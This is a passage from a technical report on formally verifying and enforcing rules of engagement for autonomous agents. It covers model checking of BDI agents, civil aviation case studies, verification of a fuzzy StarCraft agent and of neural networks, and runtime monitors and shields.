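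Even the repaired agent may break ROE-01, because no plan deletes hostile(A) if the driver surrenders. AJPF can find that breach only if the engineers included "hands raised" among the possible readings. The result also covers only two vehicles. There is good reason to expect the same result with ten, since no plan mentions two vehicles at once, but a person has to make that argument.

### What happened when researchers tried this on the Rules of the Air

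The most detailed trials of the method come from civil aviation. Britain's Rules of the Air resemble ROE in that they tell trained people how to behave and leave a good deal to their judgement, but they are public. In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, selected three of them for a simulated unmanned aircraft:

- Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on and there is danger of collision.
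- Make all turns to the left near an aerodrome, unless told otherwise.
- Don't taxi without permission.

They wanted rules that could conflict, as the first two do when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on. They began with a simple agent written for SPIN, a widely used model checker, and gave the left-turn rule an exception for approaching objects. SPIN confirmed within milliseconds that the agent obeyed all three rules. They then wrote a richer agent in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and checked it with AJPF. This agent also obeyed the rules, but each check took minutes or hours.

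Webster and colleagues tested whether the method catches mistakes by removing the priority that collision avoidance had over navigation. With this change, the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid the other plane and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the error. One planted bug isn't enough to estimate what share of bugs the method would catch, particularly as the researchers knew which rule it would break.

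The researchers then allowed the agent to disobey the rule. If the oncoming aircraft is visibly banking to its left, a sensible pilot also turns left, because turning right would make a collision more likely. The original formula is false for an agent that does this, so the researchers replaced it with separate formulas for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all of them. The change reflects good piloting, but engineers rewrote the specification to suit the agent. With ROE, the decision to make such a change would belong to the authority that issued the rule.

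Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote 23 properties for the larger 2014 follow-up, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Eight came from the Rules of the Air and fifteen from interviews with experts about airmanship, the unwritten good practice of competent pilots.

| Subject | Properties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other aircraft | 3 | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance |
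| Air traffic control | 1 | It never taxis, lines up or takes off without believing that it has clearance |
| Minimum distances | 3 | It never believes it is within 500 feet of the intruder |
| Weather | 1 | It stays put if visibility at a destination it can't contact is too low |
| Monitoring subsystems | 7 | It keeps asking the fuel system for news |
| Fuel checks | 3 | It has a belief about its fuel level when it starts to taxi |
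| Closed airspace | 2 | It diverts after a notice of closure |
| The mission | 2 | It stops pursuing the mission after completing it |
| Old fuel readings | 1 | It eventually deletes each one |

The total is slightly inflated because the three properties on avoiding other aircraft are the same formula. That formula also has no deadline, so an agent that switched to emergency avoidance only after a collision would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that some rules need tighter timing and suggest using real-time model checkers for them.

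The basic simulation also could not test distances, because it represented an intruder only as a sensor alert, and "500 feet" was just the name of an alert. The researchers built a second, more physical simulation in which two aircraft fly towards each other and the agent turns away when its sensor detects the intruder. They used AJPF to vary the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the aircraft stayed far enough from the intruder in all of the roughly one thousand cases.

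The researchers then compared this model with a high-fidelity flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in the simulator, partly because aircraft in the model changed heading instantly. After the researchers added a realistic rate of turn, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet, and the model also passed a second check of the 500-foot rule. It still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, which makes an encounter look safer than it is, although both distances are well above the limit.

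Adding physical detail to a model can reduce the range of situations it checks. The basic simulation covered every sequence of alerts, whatever had caused them, while the physical one covered only one intruder coming from one direction. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. For a checkpoint, engineers could use random alerts to check the order of warnings and shots, and use a physical model only for rules about distance.

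### A real bug that simulated flights had missed

Checking the last property in the table revealed a mistake that nobody had planted. The agent asked for its fuel level three times during a mission, but its plans deleted the old reading only two of those times. It could therefore hold two beliefs about its fuel, one out of date, and approve a route it didn't have the fuel to fly. As in the invented checkpoint example, the error is that the agent keeps a belief after it stops being true.

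AJPF reported the breach after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The researchers reran the check in a more detailed mode and found a leftover belief of 200 litres in the agent's database after the aircraft had landed and parked. The tool had shown where the breach appeared but not its cause, and they first looked at the landing plans, which were correct. The plans for taxiing at the start of the mission should have deleted the belief but didn't. After they added one deed, the check ran for nearly two hours and found no errors.

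The second run took longer because the checker can stop at the first breach it finds but must explore every reachable state to prove there are none. It explored 28 states in the failed check and 365 in the successful one.

Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. Luckcuck cites some evidence in favour of simulation. Engineers could use a crude simulator to reproduce all but one of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field tests, but they already knew which bugs they were trying to reproduce. To find the fuel bug in simulation, someone would have had to think of testing an aircraft that was short of fuel, whereas checking with AJPF required only the general requirement that old readings be removed. Someone still had to write that requirement, which isn't in the Rules of the Air.

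Both aircraft studies checked what the agent decided, given its beliefs, and assumed accurate sensors. Fisher and colleagues defend this approach partly because nobody can model the real world exactly. They propose proving that the agent never intends anything it believes will lead to a bad result. If harm still occurs, investigators know the agent did not choose it knowingly and can look for the error in its information.

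### State explosion

The main technical obstacle to this kind of proof is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as engineers add detail. An agent with four yes-or-no readings can receive 16 combinations of them at each step. Ten readings give 1,024 combinations per step and about a million billion sequences over five steps. Many sequences lead to the same state, so AJPF has far less to check because it recognises states it has already seen. Adding more agents increases the number of possibilities again, because AJPF also has to check each choice of which agent acts next.

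AJPF is also slow for each state, because it uses its own virtual machine to run a Java program that interprets the agent's plans. The successful fuel check in 2012 took about 4.6 million Java instructions per state. Computers have become faster since then, but faster hardware can't keep up with exponential growth.

Engineers can design the agent to have fewer states. The agent in the second aircraft study requested information from its subsystems one at a time instead of letting them all report at once. This protected it from information overload and left fewer combinations to check.

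Verification can also be made faster by ruling out situations that shouldn't occur. Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four readings: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Assuming that drivers never press both pedals rules out 4 of the 16 possible combinations. With this assumption and another, that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, AJPF proved a property in about 8 minutes using 1,677 states. Without them, it needed about 32 minutes and 4,906 states.

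Such assumptions can hide errors. The researchers altered the cruise control so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. AJPF still passed the program under the assumptions, although it was now wrong for drivers who broke them. Dennis proposes monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. At a checkpoint, assuming that only one vehicle approaches at a time would hide the bug with vehicles A and B.

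Engineers can also divide the system into parts and write a contract for each, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. They then prove that each part keeps to its contract and that the contracts together imply the property they want. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this to a robot that inspects a series of locations, using AJPF to check the decision-making agent against its contract. Different parts can be checked with different tools. For a convoy of self-driving vehicles, Dennis and her colleagues used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to join without the leader's confirmation. They used UPPAAL, a checker for timed systems, to prove that the vehicle ahead has already made room, because AJPF's language can't express time limits.

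The connections between the parts then need careful checking. In a similar exercise with a search-and-rescue robot, Dennis herself points out a gap: the contract required the agent to choose the hottest location from any set of locations, but the AJPF proof covered only the particular locations the engineers had put into the simulation.

State explosion matters for ROE because commanders can change the rules overnight. If each of the ten checkpoint ROE took as long as the successful fuel check, a full recheck would take about twenty hours on one machine. Engineers could run the checks in parallel, but they would still need time to repair the plans and check them again.

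### Proving that an agent picks the best of several bad plans

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a BDI agent that uses a given ethical policy to choose among its plans. It shows that a tool can verify that the agent always picks the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies AJPF to a separate "governor", a component that assesses a robot's options and removes all but the most ethical.

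Against the gunman among bystanders, for example, the agent can shoot back, which breaks ROE-08, or withdraw, which leaves the gate unguarded. If ROE-08 ranks above the duty to guard the gate, the agent should withdraw. The property to check is that the agent never starts a plan while it believes a plan with a less serious breach is available. When every plan involves a breach, this property is more useful than "never break ROE-08" because it still distinguishes good conduct from bad.

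The proof takes the ranking as given. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that engineers can't settle the ranking just by asking the people affected what they value, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. Settling it is easier for ROE in one respect, because a commander has the authority to impose a ranking even if others would have chosen differently.

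### Checking a naval mission before launch

Brutzman and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, check the mission instead of the agent's program. They divide the control of a robot into three levels, much as a ship's crew divides its work. The lowest level carries out single commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", the middle handles tasks such as searching an area, and the top corresponds to the ship's command. Their checks apply to the top level.

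Brutzman and colleagues draw a mission as a graph called a Mission Execution Automaton. Each point on the graph is a goal that takes some time to carry out, and each goal can end in success, failure or constraint. Failure means final failure, so an engine that doesn't start at the first attempt doesn't count, because the vehicle can keep trying. A goal ends in constraint when the vehicle detects that carrying on would break an ethical limit. They distinguish this from failure because it often calls for a different response, such as consulting a commander before using lethal force.

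Their published example is a search-and-sample mission. A simple version for an underwater vehicle, with invented details, could look like this:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the area | Go to 2 | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Surface and consult the commander | Go to 4 | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Return to the ship | Mission complete | Mission aborted | Mission aborted |

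Suppose the constraint is to stay at least 200 metres from any diver. If the vehicle detects a diver during the search, it surfaces, reports, and then goes home. There are only 27 routes through this graph, and all of them end if each goal ends. Loops would make this harder to prove. Brutzman and colleagues at first restricted loops but now allow them if the planner adds a time limit.

The planner writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format. Software can translate an AVCL file into programming languages such as Java, and into web pages and maps for people to read. The commander and the vehicle can therefore work from the same source.

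Another translation produces input for the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. This one is written in OWL, a standard ontology language, and covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Its "canExecute" relation means that a vehicle can complete a particular goal, and "canIdentify" means that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to breach a particular constraint. A reasoning program can then test whether the vehicles in the plan can carry out every goal and recognise every constraint. It can also test whether at least one route might achieve the mission, which guards against plans that are harmless only because they cannot achieve it.

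If the vehicle's sonar can't distinguish a diver from a seal, the engineer should leave out the "canIdentify" relation for the diver constraint. The check then fails, and the planner has to add a better-equipped vehicle or change the mission. But if the engineer optimistically enters the relation, the check passes, because the ontology doesn't model the sonar.

Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that much lies outside the model. The conditions under which a goal succeeds or fails, and those that signal an imminent breach, appear only in accompanying text and diagrams, so in the proof, "within 200 metres of a diver" is only a label. Their claim that the ontology can prove that no run of the mission violates a constraint depends on the vehicle recognising the situation and its software following the graph. They also assume that the planner has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities.

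OWL can miss mistakes in a plan. It makes an open-world assumption, which means that a fact missing from the data may still be true. Suppose the ontology requires every goal to have a vehicle that can execute it, and the planner forgets to assign one to the sampling goal. An OWL reasoner may conclude that some unnamed vehicle can take the sample, rather than report an error. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. If a rule permits only one next goal after success and the planner lists two by mistake, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal. Brutzman and colleagues report unwanted inferences of both kinds and were exploring SHACL, a language for checking data against required patterns, as a replacement. They had earlier tried Prolog, a logic programming language, but rejected it because some queries might never finish.

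### What each check would find

AJPF and the ontology would catch different mistakes. The ontology could not find the bug with vehicles A and B because it contains nothing about what the vehicle's software remembers from one moment to the next. AJPF's simulated surroundings supply the reading "diver nearby" whether or not any real sensor could produce it, so AJPF could not find the inadequate sonar. A mission planner with both tools would have good reason to use both, starting with the ontology, because proving how an agent responds to a warning is of little use if the agent will never receive it.

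The evidence for AJPF is stronger than the evidence for the ontology. The aircraft studies give their formulas and run times and report a real bug. Brutzman and colleagues have long experience with underwater vehicles, but their 2022 paper gives no run times and no example of a faulty mission that the ontology caught.

The ontology is easier to read, since a naval officer can follow a mission graph but few officers could check a temporal formula. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which recommends BDI agents and AJPF for a system's high-level decisions, suggests translating the verified formulas back into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with what they asked for. For ROE, a military lawyer could then approve a sentence in ordinary language, though someone would have to check that it matched the formula.

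Both checks cover only plans written before launch. Fisher and colleagues did not consider in detail agents that learn or make up new plans during a mission. A new plan can lead to states that the checker never explored, so someone has to run the check again before a proof covers the changed agent.

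## Can a learned policy be explained and proved to follow the rules?

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions produced by training, so there are no hand-written plans for a tool like AJPF to check. Once training stops, though, the policy is fixed, and engineers can try to prove properties of it. Their success depends mostly on the policy's form. If training only fills in the details of rules expressed in words, people can read the result and an ordinary model checker can handle it. If training sets the numerical weights of a neural network, a proof takes far more computation and people can read very little of the policy.

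### A StarCraft agent made of readable rules

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, trained an agent to fight short battles in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and then checked it against four specifications. The agent controls six marines, a siege tank and a medivac (an aircraft that heals the marines) against sixteen zerglings, fast creatures that attack at close range. The tank's shells also hurt friendly units near the target, so the agent must decide whether to fire at an enemy when the shot would also hit somebody else, a decision that ROE often govern. The researchers drew the specifications from their knowledge of the game, not from an armed force, and the bystanders are the agent's own marines.

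The agent consists of fuzzy rules, which attach numbers to words such as "low" and "high". In an invented example, a marine with 30% of its health counts as 0.8 "low" and 0.2 "moderate". One rule gives a marine with low health a healing bid of 0.75, and another gives a marine with moderate health a bid of 0.50, so both apply in part. Fuzzy systems differ in how they combine rules, but a weighted average would give this marine a bid of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. The medivac then heals the marine with the highest bid.

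A complete table of fuzzy rules needs one rule for every combination of labels. With five labels per input, two inputs need 25 rules and four inputs need 625. Ernest and colleagues avoided large tables by arranging small ones in a tree. For the tank, one table rates how effective a shot would be, another rates how safe it would be for friendly units, and a third combines the two ratings into a firing bid. The tank fires only if its highest bid is above 0.50. The three tables need 75 rules in total instead of 625. The whole agent has 150 rules, whereas a single table for all its decisions would have needed about 39 million.

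A genetic algorithm chose the definitions of the labels and the conclusions of the rules. It began with 60 candidate agents, each with its own set. Each candidate fought the battle three times and kept its worst score, so that one lucky fight could not carry a poor candidate forward. The algorithm then combined and randomly altered candidates, favouring those with high scores, to produce the next generation. Training ran for 50 generations, or 9,000 battles (60 × 50 × 3). When the game's built-in controllers run both sides, the marines lose with at least seven zerglings left on average. The best trained agent killed all sixteen zerglings and lost two marines.

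A version that used one table of 625 rules for the tank's decision, instead of three small tables, finished with a slightly higher score, but the researchers trained each version only once and training is partly random. They kept the three tables because small tables are easier to verify and explain. The agent can report, for example, that a marine's bid on a target is very high because the target's health is very low and no other marine is attacking it. The report gives only the best-fitting label for each input, so it leaves out any other rules that contributed to the bid. Ernest and colleagues did not test whether these reports help people, but other researchers have studied that question with players of strategy games.

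### What the checker found

The researchers turned each specification into a formula by replacing its words with numbers between 0 and 1:

| Specification | If ... | ... then | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing | a marine's health is above 0.75 and nothing is attacking it | its healing bid is below 0.25 | Failed |
| Marine fire | a target's health is below 0.15 and another marine is already attacking it | a marine's bid on it is below 0.25 | Held |
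| Wounded marine | a tank shot would splash friendly units, the weakest of them has health between 0.15 and 0.40, and the shot's effectiveness is below 0.75 | the firing bid is below 0.50 | Failed |
| No splash | a tank shot would splash any friendly unit | the firing bid is below 0.50 | Failed |

They checked the formulas with JKind, a model checker that can handle variables with infinitely many possible values. If JKind proves a formula, the formula holds for every input, including those that never came up in the 9,000 battles.

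The agent met the marine-fire specification even though nobody had asked for it, presumably because wasted shots had lowered candidates' scores during training. The healing specification failed for a marine with full health and no attacker, whose bid was 0.3. Only one rule applies in that case, and its conclusion was a "low" bid. The researchers changed this to "very low", and the specification then held. The change also improved the agent's play. In a small staged battle, the original medivac healed the less injured of two marines first and the other died, while the repaired one kept both alive.

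The wounded-marine specification needed more work, because three tables contribute to the tank's bid. JKind's counterexample gives the value at each stage:

1. The shot would do splash damage of 0.75 to the enemy, and the target's health is 0.583. The effectiveness table rates the shot 0.5.
2. The shot would do splash damage of 0.35 to friendly units, the weakest of which has health of 0.25. The safety table also rates the shot 0.5.
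3. From these two ratings, the last table produces a firing bid of 0.55.

Friendly damage is above zero, 0.25 is between 0.15 and 0.40, and effectiveness is below 0.75, so the bid had to be below 0.50. The tank fires at a bid of 0.55.

A designer can see what is wrong because each intermediate number has a meaning. A rating of 0.5 is high for a shot that would hit a marine with a quarter of its health left. Ernest and colleagues lowered the safety table's ratings until JKind proved the formula. Changing either of the other tables could probably have worked too, but they wanted each table to keep measuring what its name suggests. The medivac and the marines use separate tables, so this repair couldn't invalidate the results for those units. A counterexample for a neural network would also list inputs and an output, but the values in between would usually have no names. Engineers would have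 to retrain the network and check all of it again.

The specification itself had a gap that the proof did not reveal. In another staged battle, the repaired tank fired at zerglings surrounding a marine who was close to death, and killed the marine and two zerglings. This broke no rule, because the marine's health was below 0.15 and the specification covers only health between 0.15 and 0.40. The formula also checks only the weakest unit in the blast. If a marine with health of 0.10 stands beside one with 0.25, the "if" part is false and the tank may hit both. People have to find such gaps by validation, because the agent does exactly what the formula requires.

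### What a stricter rule cost the mission

The no-splash specification closes both gaps by forbidding any shot that would splash a friendly unit. The researchers adjusted the tank's tables by hand until JKind proved that the agent complied, then ran it in the same staged battle, with one tank and two marines against six zerglings:

| Version of the agent | Marines killed by the tank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
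| As trained | 2 | Won; only the tank survived |
| Repaired for the wounded-marine rule | 1 | Won; the tank and one marine survived |
| Repaired for the no-splash rule | 0 | Lost; the zerglings killed both marines |

Under the no-splash rule, the tank held its fire while the zerglings crowded around a marine, which was when a shell would have done the most damage. The zerglings killed both marines and then closed in on the tank, which can't hit anything next to it.

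The agent had learned to make such trades because of how training scored it. The score rewarded surviving marines and remaining friendly health, and deducted the enemy's remaining health and a small penalty for time. A marine killed by the tank therefore counted the same as one killed by a zergling. ROE govern what a force does and not only how many people survive, so they do not treat those deaths as equal. A commander may reasonably accept a higher risk of losing the gate in return for a guarantee that the agent won't shoot through bystanders. ROE-08, the checkpoint rule on noncombatants, reflects the same choice.

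One staged battle shows that a strict rule can make a mission fail, but not how often. It may also make the rule look more damaging than it is, because the researchers imposed the rule on an agent that had learned its tactics without it. An agent trained under the rule might fire earlier, while the zerglings are still far from the marines, or move the marines out of the way. Ernest and colleagues say that counterexamples could be fed back into training, but they made their own repairs by hand. It would be sensible to retrain the agent under each version of a rule and compare the results over many battles before a commander chose between them.

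### What the StarCraft proof leaves out

The theorems cover the controller's bids, not what happens in the game. A siege tank in StarCraft II has no built-in way to hold its fire, so a bid below 0.50 doesn't by itself stop it from shooting. In their test battles, the researchers placed a building off screen for the tank to shoot at instead. Like the proofs about BDI agents, these proofs assume accurate inputs, in this case the predicted splash damage. Ernest and colleagues suggest adding parts of the game, such as movement and damage, to the model so that a checker could prove how many units are certain to survive, but they expect this to be much harder.

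The study is also small. The agent trained on a single scenario, and the researchers did not compare it with a neural network or human players. All three researchers work for Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used to build and train the agent. They can't release that software or the trained agent, so outsiders can't repeat the check on the same agent. Anyone with the rule tables could still confirm the counterexamples by hand, but the study's limits are a reason to want an independent trial on a larger problem.

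### Why neural networks are harder to check

Most learned policies are neural networks. A common kind computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each sum and its ReLU form a neuron, whose output goes to the next layer of neurons.

Even two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a network computes a firing bid from two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

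bid = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

An engineer wants to prove that the bid never exceeds 1. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest value of each part. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second does too, so the bid is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove the claim and doesn't disprove it.

The method gives a loose answer because it treats the neurons as independent, when in fact x − y and y − x can't both be positive. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

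- If x is at least y, the second ReLU is zero and the bid is x − y, which is at most 1.
- If x is less than y, the first ReLU is zero and the bid is y − x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

One split was enough here because the two sums are mirror images of each other. In general, each neuron whose sum could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give about 2 × 10^90. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a score, as in the StarCraft study.)

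In practice, many neurons need no split. If x is between 0.6 and 1 and y is between 0 and 0.4, then x − y is always positive and only one case remains. Modern verifiers use this in a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds and stop if those are enough to decide whether the rule holds. Otherwise, they divide the inputs into smaller regions or split on a neuron, then calculate again. Proofs tend to be easier when a rule covers a smaller region of inputs. A rule of engagement such as "never fire unless hostile intent is confirmed" covers an enormous range of situations, so it tends to be harder to prove.

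### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 neural networks to advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. Each network had 300 neurons, took five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and scored each of five possible advisories.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that could check networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, a network without its ReLUs is a set of linear formulas, which standard solvers handle easily. Reluplex solves those first, temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017), which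 uses Reluplex to look for regions where a network's answer is stable, notes that the solver can often ignore many of the ReLUs.

The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The problems are now a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, since the three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

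The field has also grown. Seven tools competed in the 2025 edition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and thirteen in 2026. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%. Its results on five sets of problems show where the difficulty lies:

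| Networks | Parameters (weights) | Inputs | Problems α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

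The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the time limits differ and the easiest CIFAR-100 problems had been removed. The properties being verified also differ. Engineers can express "the other aircraft is far away" as a range for one ACAS Xu input, but nobody can express "there may be a child in the back seat" as ranges for 3,072 pixel values. The image problems therefore test only whether the network's classification stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. For an agent at a checkpoint, a verifier is more useful on the part of the policy that chooses an action from a few meaningful numbers than on the part that interprets the camera images.

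Large modern networks are still far too big to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, have only about 70,000 parameters. The researchers who proposed them deliberately cut the number of layers to make verification feasible.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 results, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, users have to trust the tool. The organisers don't know the right answer to most of the problems, so an error can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Developers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the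 AI coding tool Claude Code, and the need for such proofs will grow if more verifiers are built this way. The results show no wrong answers by Vibecheck, but a military certifier would want better evidence than that.

### Rules about one decision and rules about a whole mission

The competition mostly tests what Marzari and colleagues call step-wise properties, which concern a single decision. ROE-01 fits this form well. If a network receives "hostile intent confirmed" as an input of 0 or 1 and scores each possible action, an engineer can use a verifier to check whether "fire" ever gets the highest score when that input is 0.

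ROE-02 and ROE-03 depend on what happened earlier. One solution is to keep that history outside the network, in ordinary code that records whether the agent has identified and warned each contact and passes "identified" and "warned" to the network as further inputs. The rule that a warning must come before force then becomes another step-wise property, that "fire" never gets the highest score while "warned" is 0. Engineers still have to prove that the code keeps its records correctly, and could use a tool such as AJPF to do so. The alternative is a recurrent network, which carries its own memory from one step to the next. Marzari and colleagues list the verification of such policies as an open problem, because it's hard to work out which memory states the network could reach.

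Other rules depend on how the world responds to the agent's actions. To prove that a drone never crosses a boundary, engineers need a model of its flight as well as the policy, because a series of turns that each look acceptable may still carry it across. A verifier can calculate the region the drone could reach after each step, but it has to round that region outwards every time. If each step made the region 10% too wide, it would be nearly seven times too wide after 20 steps, and the proof would probably fail even for a safe drone.

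A safety certificate is a function, often itself a neural network, that marks some states as safe. The verifier proves that no marked state breaks the rule, and that the policy's next action from any marked state leads to another marked state. An agent that starts in a marked state will then never break the rule, however long the mission lasts, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the steps one by one. The best tools proved six of the competition's 12 certificate problems and found faults in the other six. The systems in these problems have at most six state variables, and the proofs assume that the model of their motion is right.

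Sasaki (2026) describes a separate contest, part of the ARCH-COMP series, for networks that control a moving system. Only four tools took part in 2026, compared with thirteen in VNN-COMP, which suggests that this kind of verification is much less mature.

When a policy fails a check, engineers may also want to know how much of the input space is affected. Marzari and colleagues review methods that map the whole region in which a policy chooses a forbidden action. On one collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the region. A sampling method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A map like this could help engineers decide where to add training data, or where a shield should override the policy. It could not show that the agent never breaks the rule, because it misses nearly a tenth of the forbidden region.

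### Distilling a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to copy the network's behaviour into something people can read. Engineers run the network in a simulator, record each situation with the action it chose, and train a decision tree to predict the action from the situation. This is called distillation. A tree for the checkpoint might look like this:

```
Hostile intent confirmed?
  no  -> watch
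  yes -> Warned already?
           no  -> warn
           yes -> fire
```

Proving ROE-01 for this tree takes a few seconds of reading, since the only path to "fire" passes through "hostile intent confirmed", but the proof covers only the tree, not the network. If the two agree in 99.9% of 100,000 recorded situations, they disagree in 100, and in any of those the network may fire at someone whose hostile intent nobody has confirmed. Even perfect agreement on the recordings wouldn't prove that the network follows the rule, because it will meet situations that the simulator never produced. Distillation is also likely to lose the cases that matter most. A small tree has to ignore some of the network's behaviour to stay readable, and training removes rare behaviour first because it hardly affects overall agreement.

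Engineers can close this gap by controlling the agent with the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the software that makes the decisions, as it does in the StarCraft study, where the readable rules are the policy itself. However, the tree may perform worse than the network, and it needs its own tests because its mistakes can lead to situations the network never encountered.

If the network performs too well to be replaced by the tree, engineers can try to prove that the two agree. Each path through this tree corresponds to a simple range of inputs, such as "hostile intent is 1, warned is 0, and everything else can take any value". A verifier can check whether the network chooses the tree's action throughout that range. If it does so for every path, anything proved about the tree's choices also holds for the network's. But the verifier then has to cover every possible input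 to the network, which is the hard problem that distillation was meant to avoid. To prove ROE-01 alone, it would be easier to check the network directly, and only for inputs where hostile intent is unconfirmed.

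## How can the rules be enforced while the agent runs?

Engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network will follow the rules, and even a proof about a simpler agent may rest on assumptions that fail in the field. They can instead put a small program between the agent and its weapons or motors to check each action before the machine carries it out. The agent may still choose an action that breaks the rules, but engineers only have to prove that the program will block it.

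### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor reads the agent's events as they happen and compares them with a specification. For ROE-02 (identify before escalating), it needs one yes-or-no entry for each contact. The entry starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when the sensors identify the contact. If the agent escalates against a contact whose entry is still "no", the monitor reports a breach. It doesn't need to know how the agent reached its decision, so the same monitor works for hand-written plans and for a neural network. (Language-model agents need monitors too, but raise problems of their own.)

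Luckcuck writes that the monitor can respond to a breach by logging it, alerting a person or preventing the action. He adds that engineers can often reuse the formula they wrote for checking the agent before launch. A monitor can also check the assumptions behind an earlier proof. In one system he cites, a model checker showed that an autonomous vehicle always kept a safe distance from others, and a monitor stopped the vehicle if its surroundings no longer matched the model.

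Monitors can also check a single unreliable component. Luckcuck's example is a driverless car whose image classifier keeps switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" because somebody is pushing a bicycle across the road. A monitor can make the car slow down if the classifier hasn't settled within a set time. At the checkpoint, a similar monitor could stop the agent from using force while its classifier alternated between "rifle" and "tripod". The monitor wouldn't help if the classifier settled on the wrong answer.

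### Building a shield as a game

A shield is a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions. For ROE-01, the shield only has to check the current state, and it blocks force against any contact whose hostile intent is unconfirmed. Rules about boundaries are harder to enforce because a vehicle can't stop instantly. By the time its next move would take it over the line, it may be too late to prevent the crossing.

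*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. Each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes, then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. Engineers compute this region in advance, and the shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the game inside it.

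Suppose a ground vehicle is driving along a line of cells towards a forbidden zone that starts at distance 0. On each turn, a moving vehicle can go on, which takes it two cells forward, or brake, which takes it one cell forward and then stops it. To keep the example short, a stopped vehicle stays where it is. A program can find the winning region as follows:

1. List every state outside the zone.
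2. Remove any state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. This removes "moving at one cell", because braking takes the vehicle to 0 and going on takes it even further in.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. Here the next pass removes nothing, because a vehicle moving at two cells or more can still brake in time.

The table compares the resulting shield with a simpler check that looks only at the next state.

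| Distance of moving vehicle | Going on leads to | Braking leads to | Next-state check allows | Shield allows |
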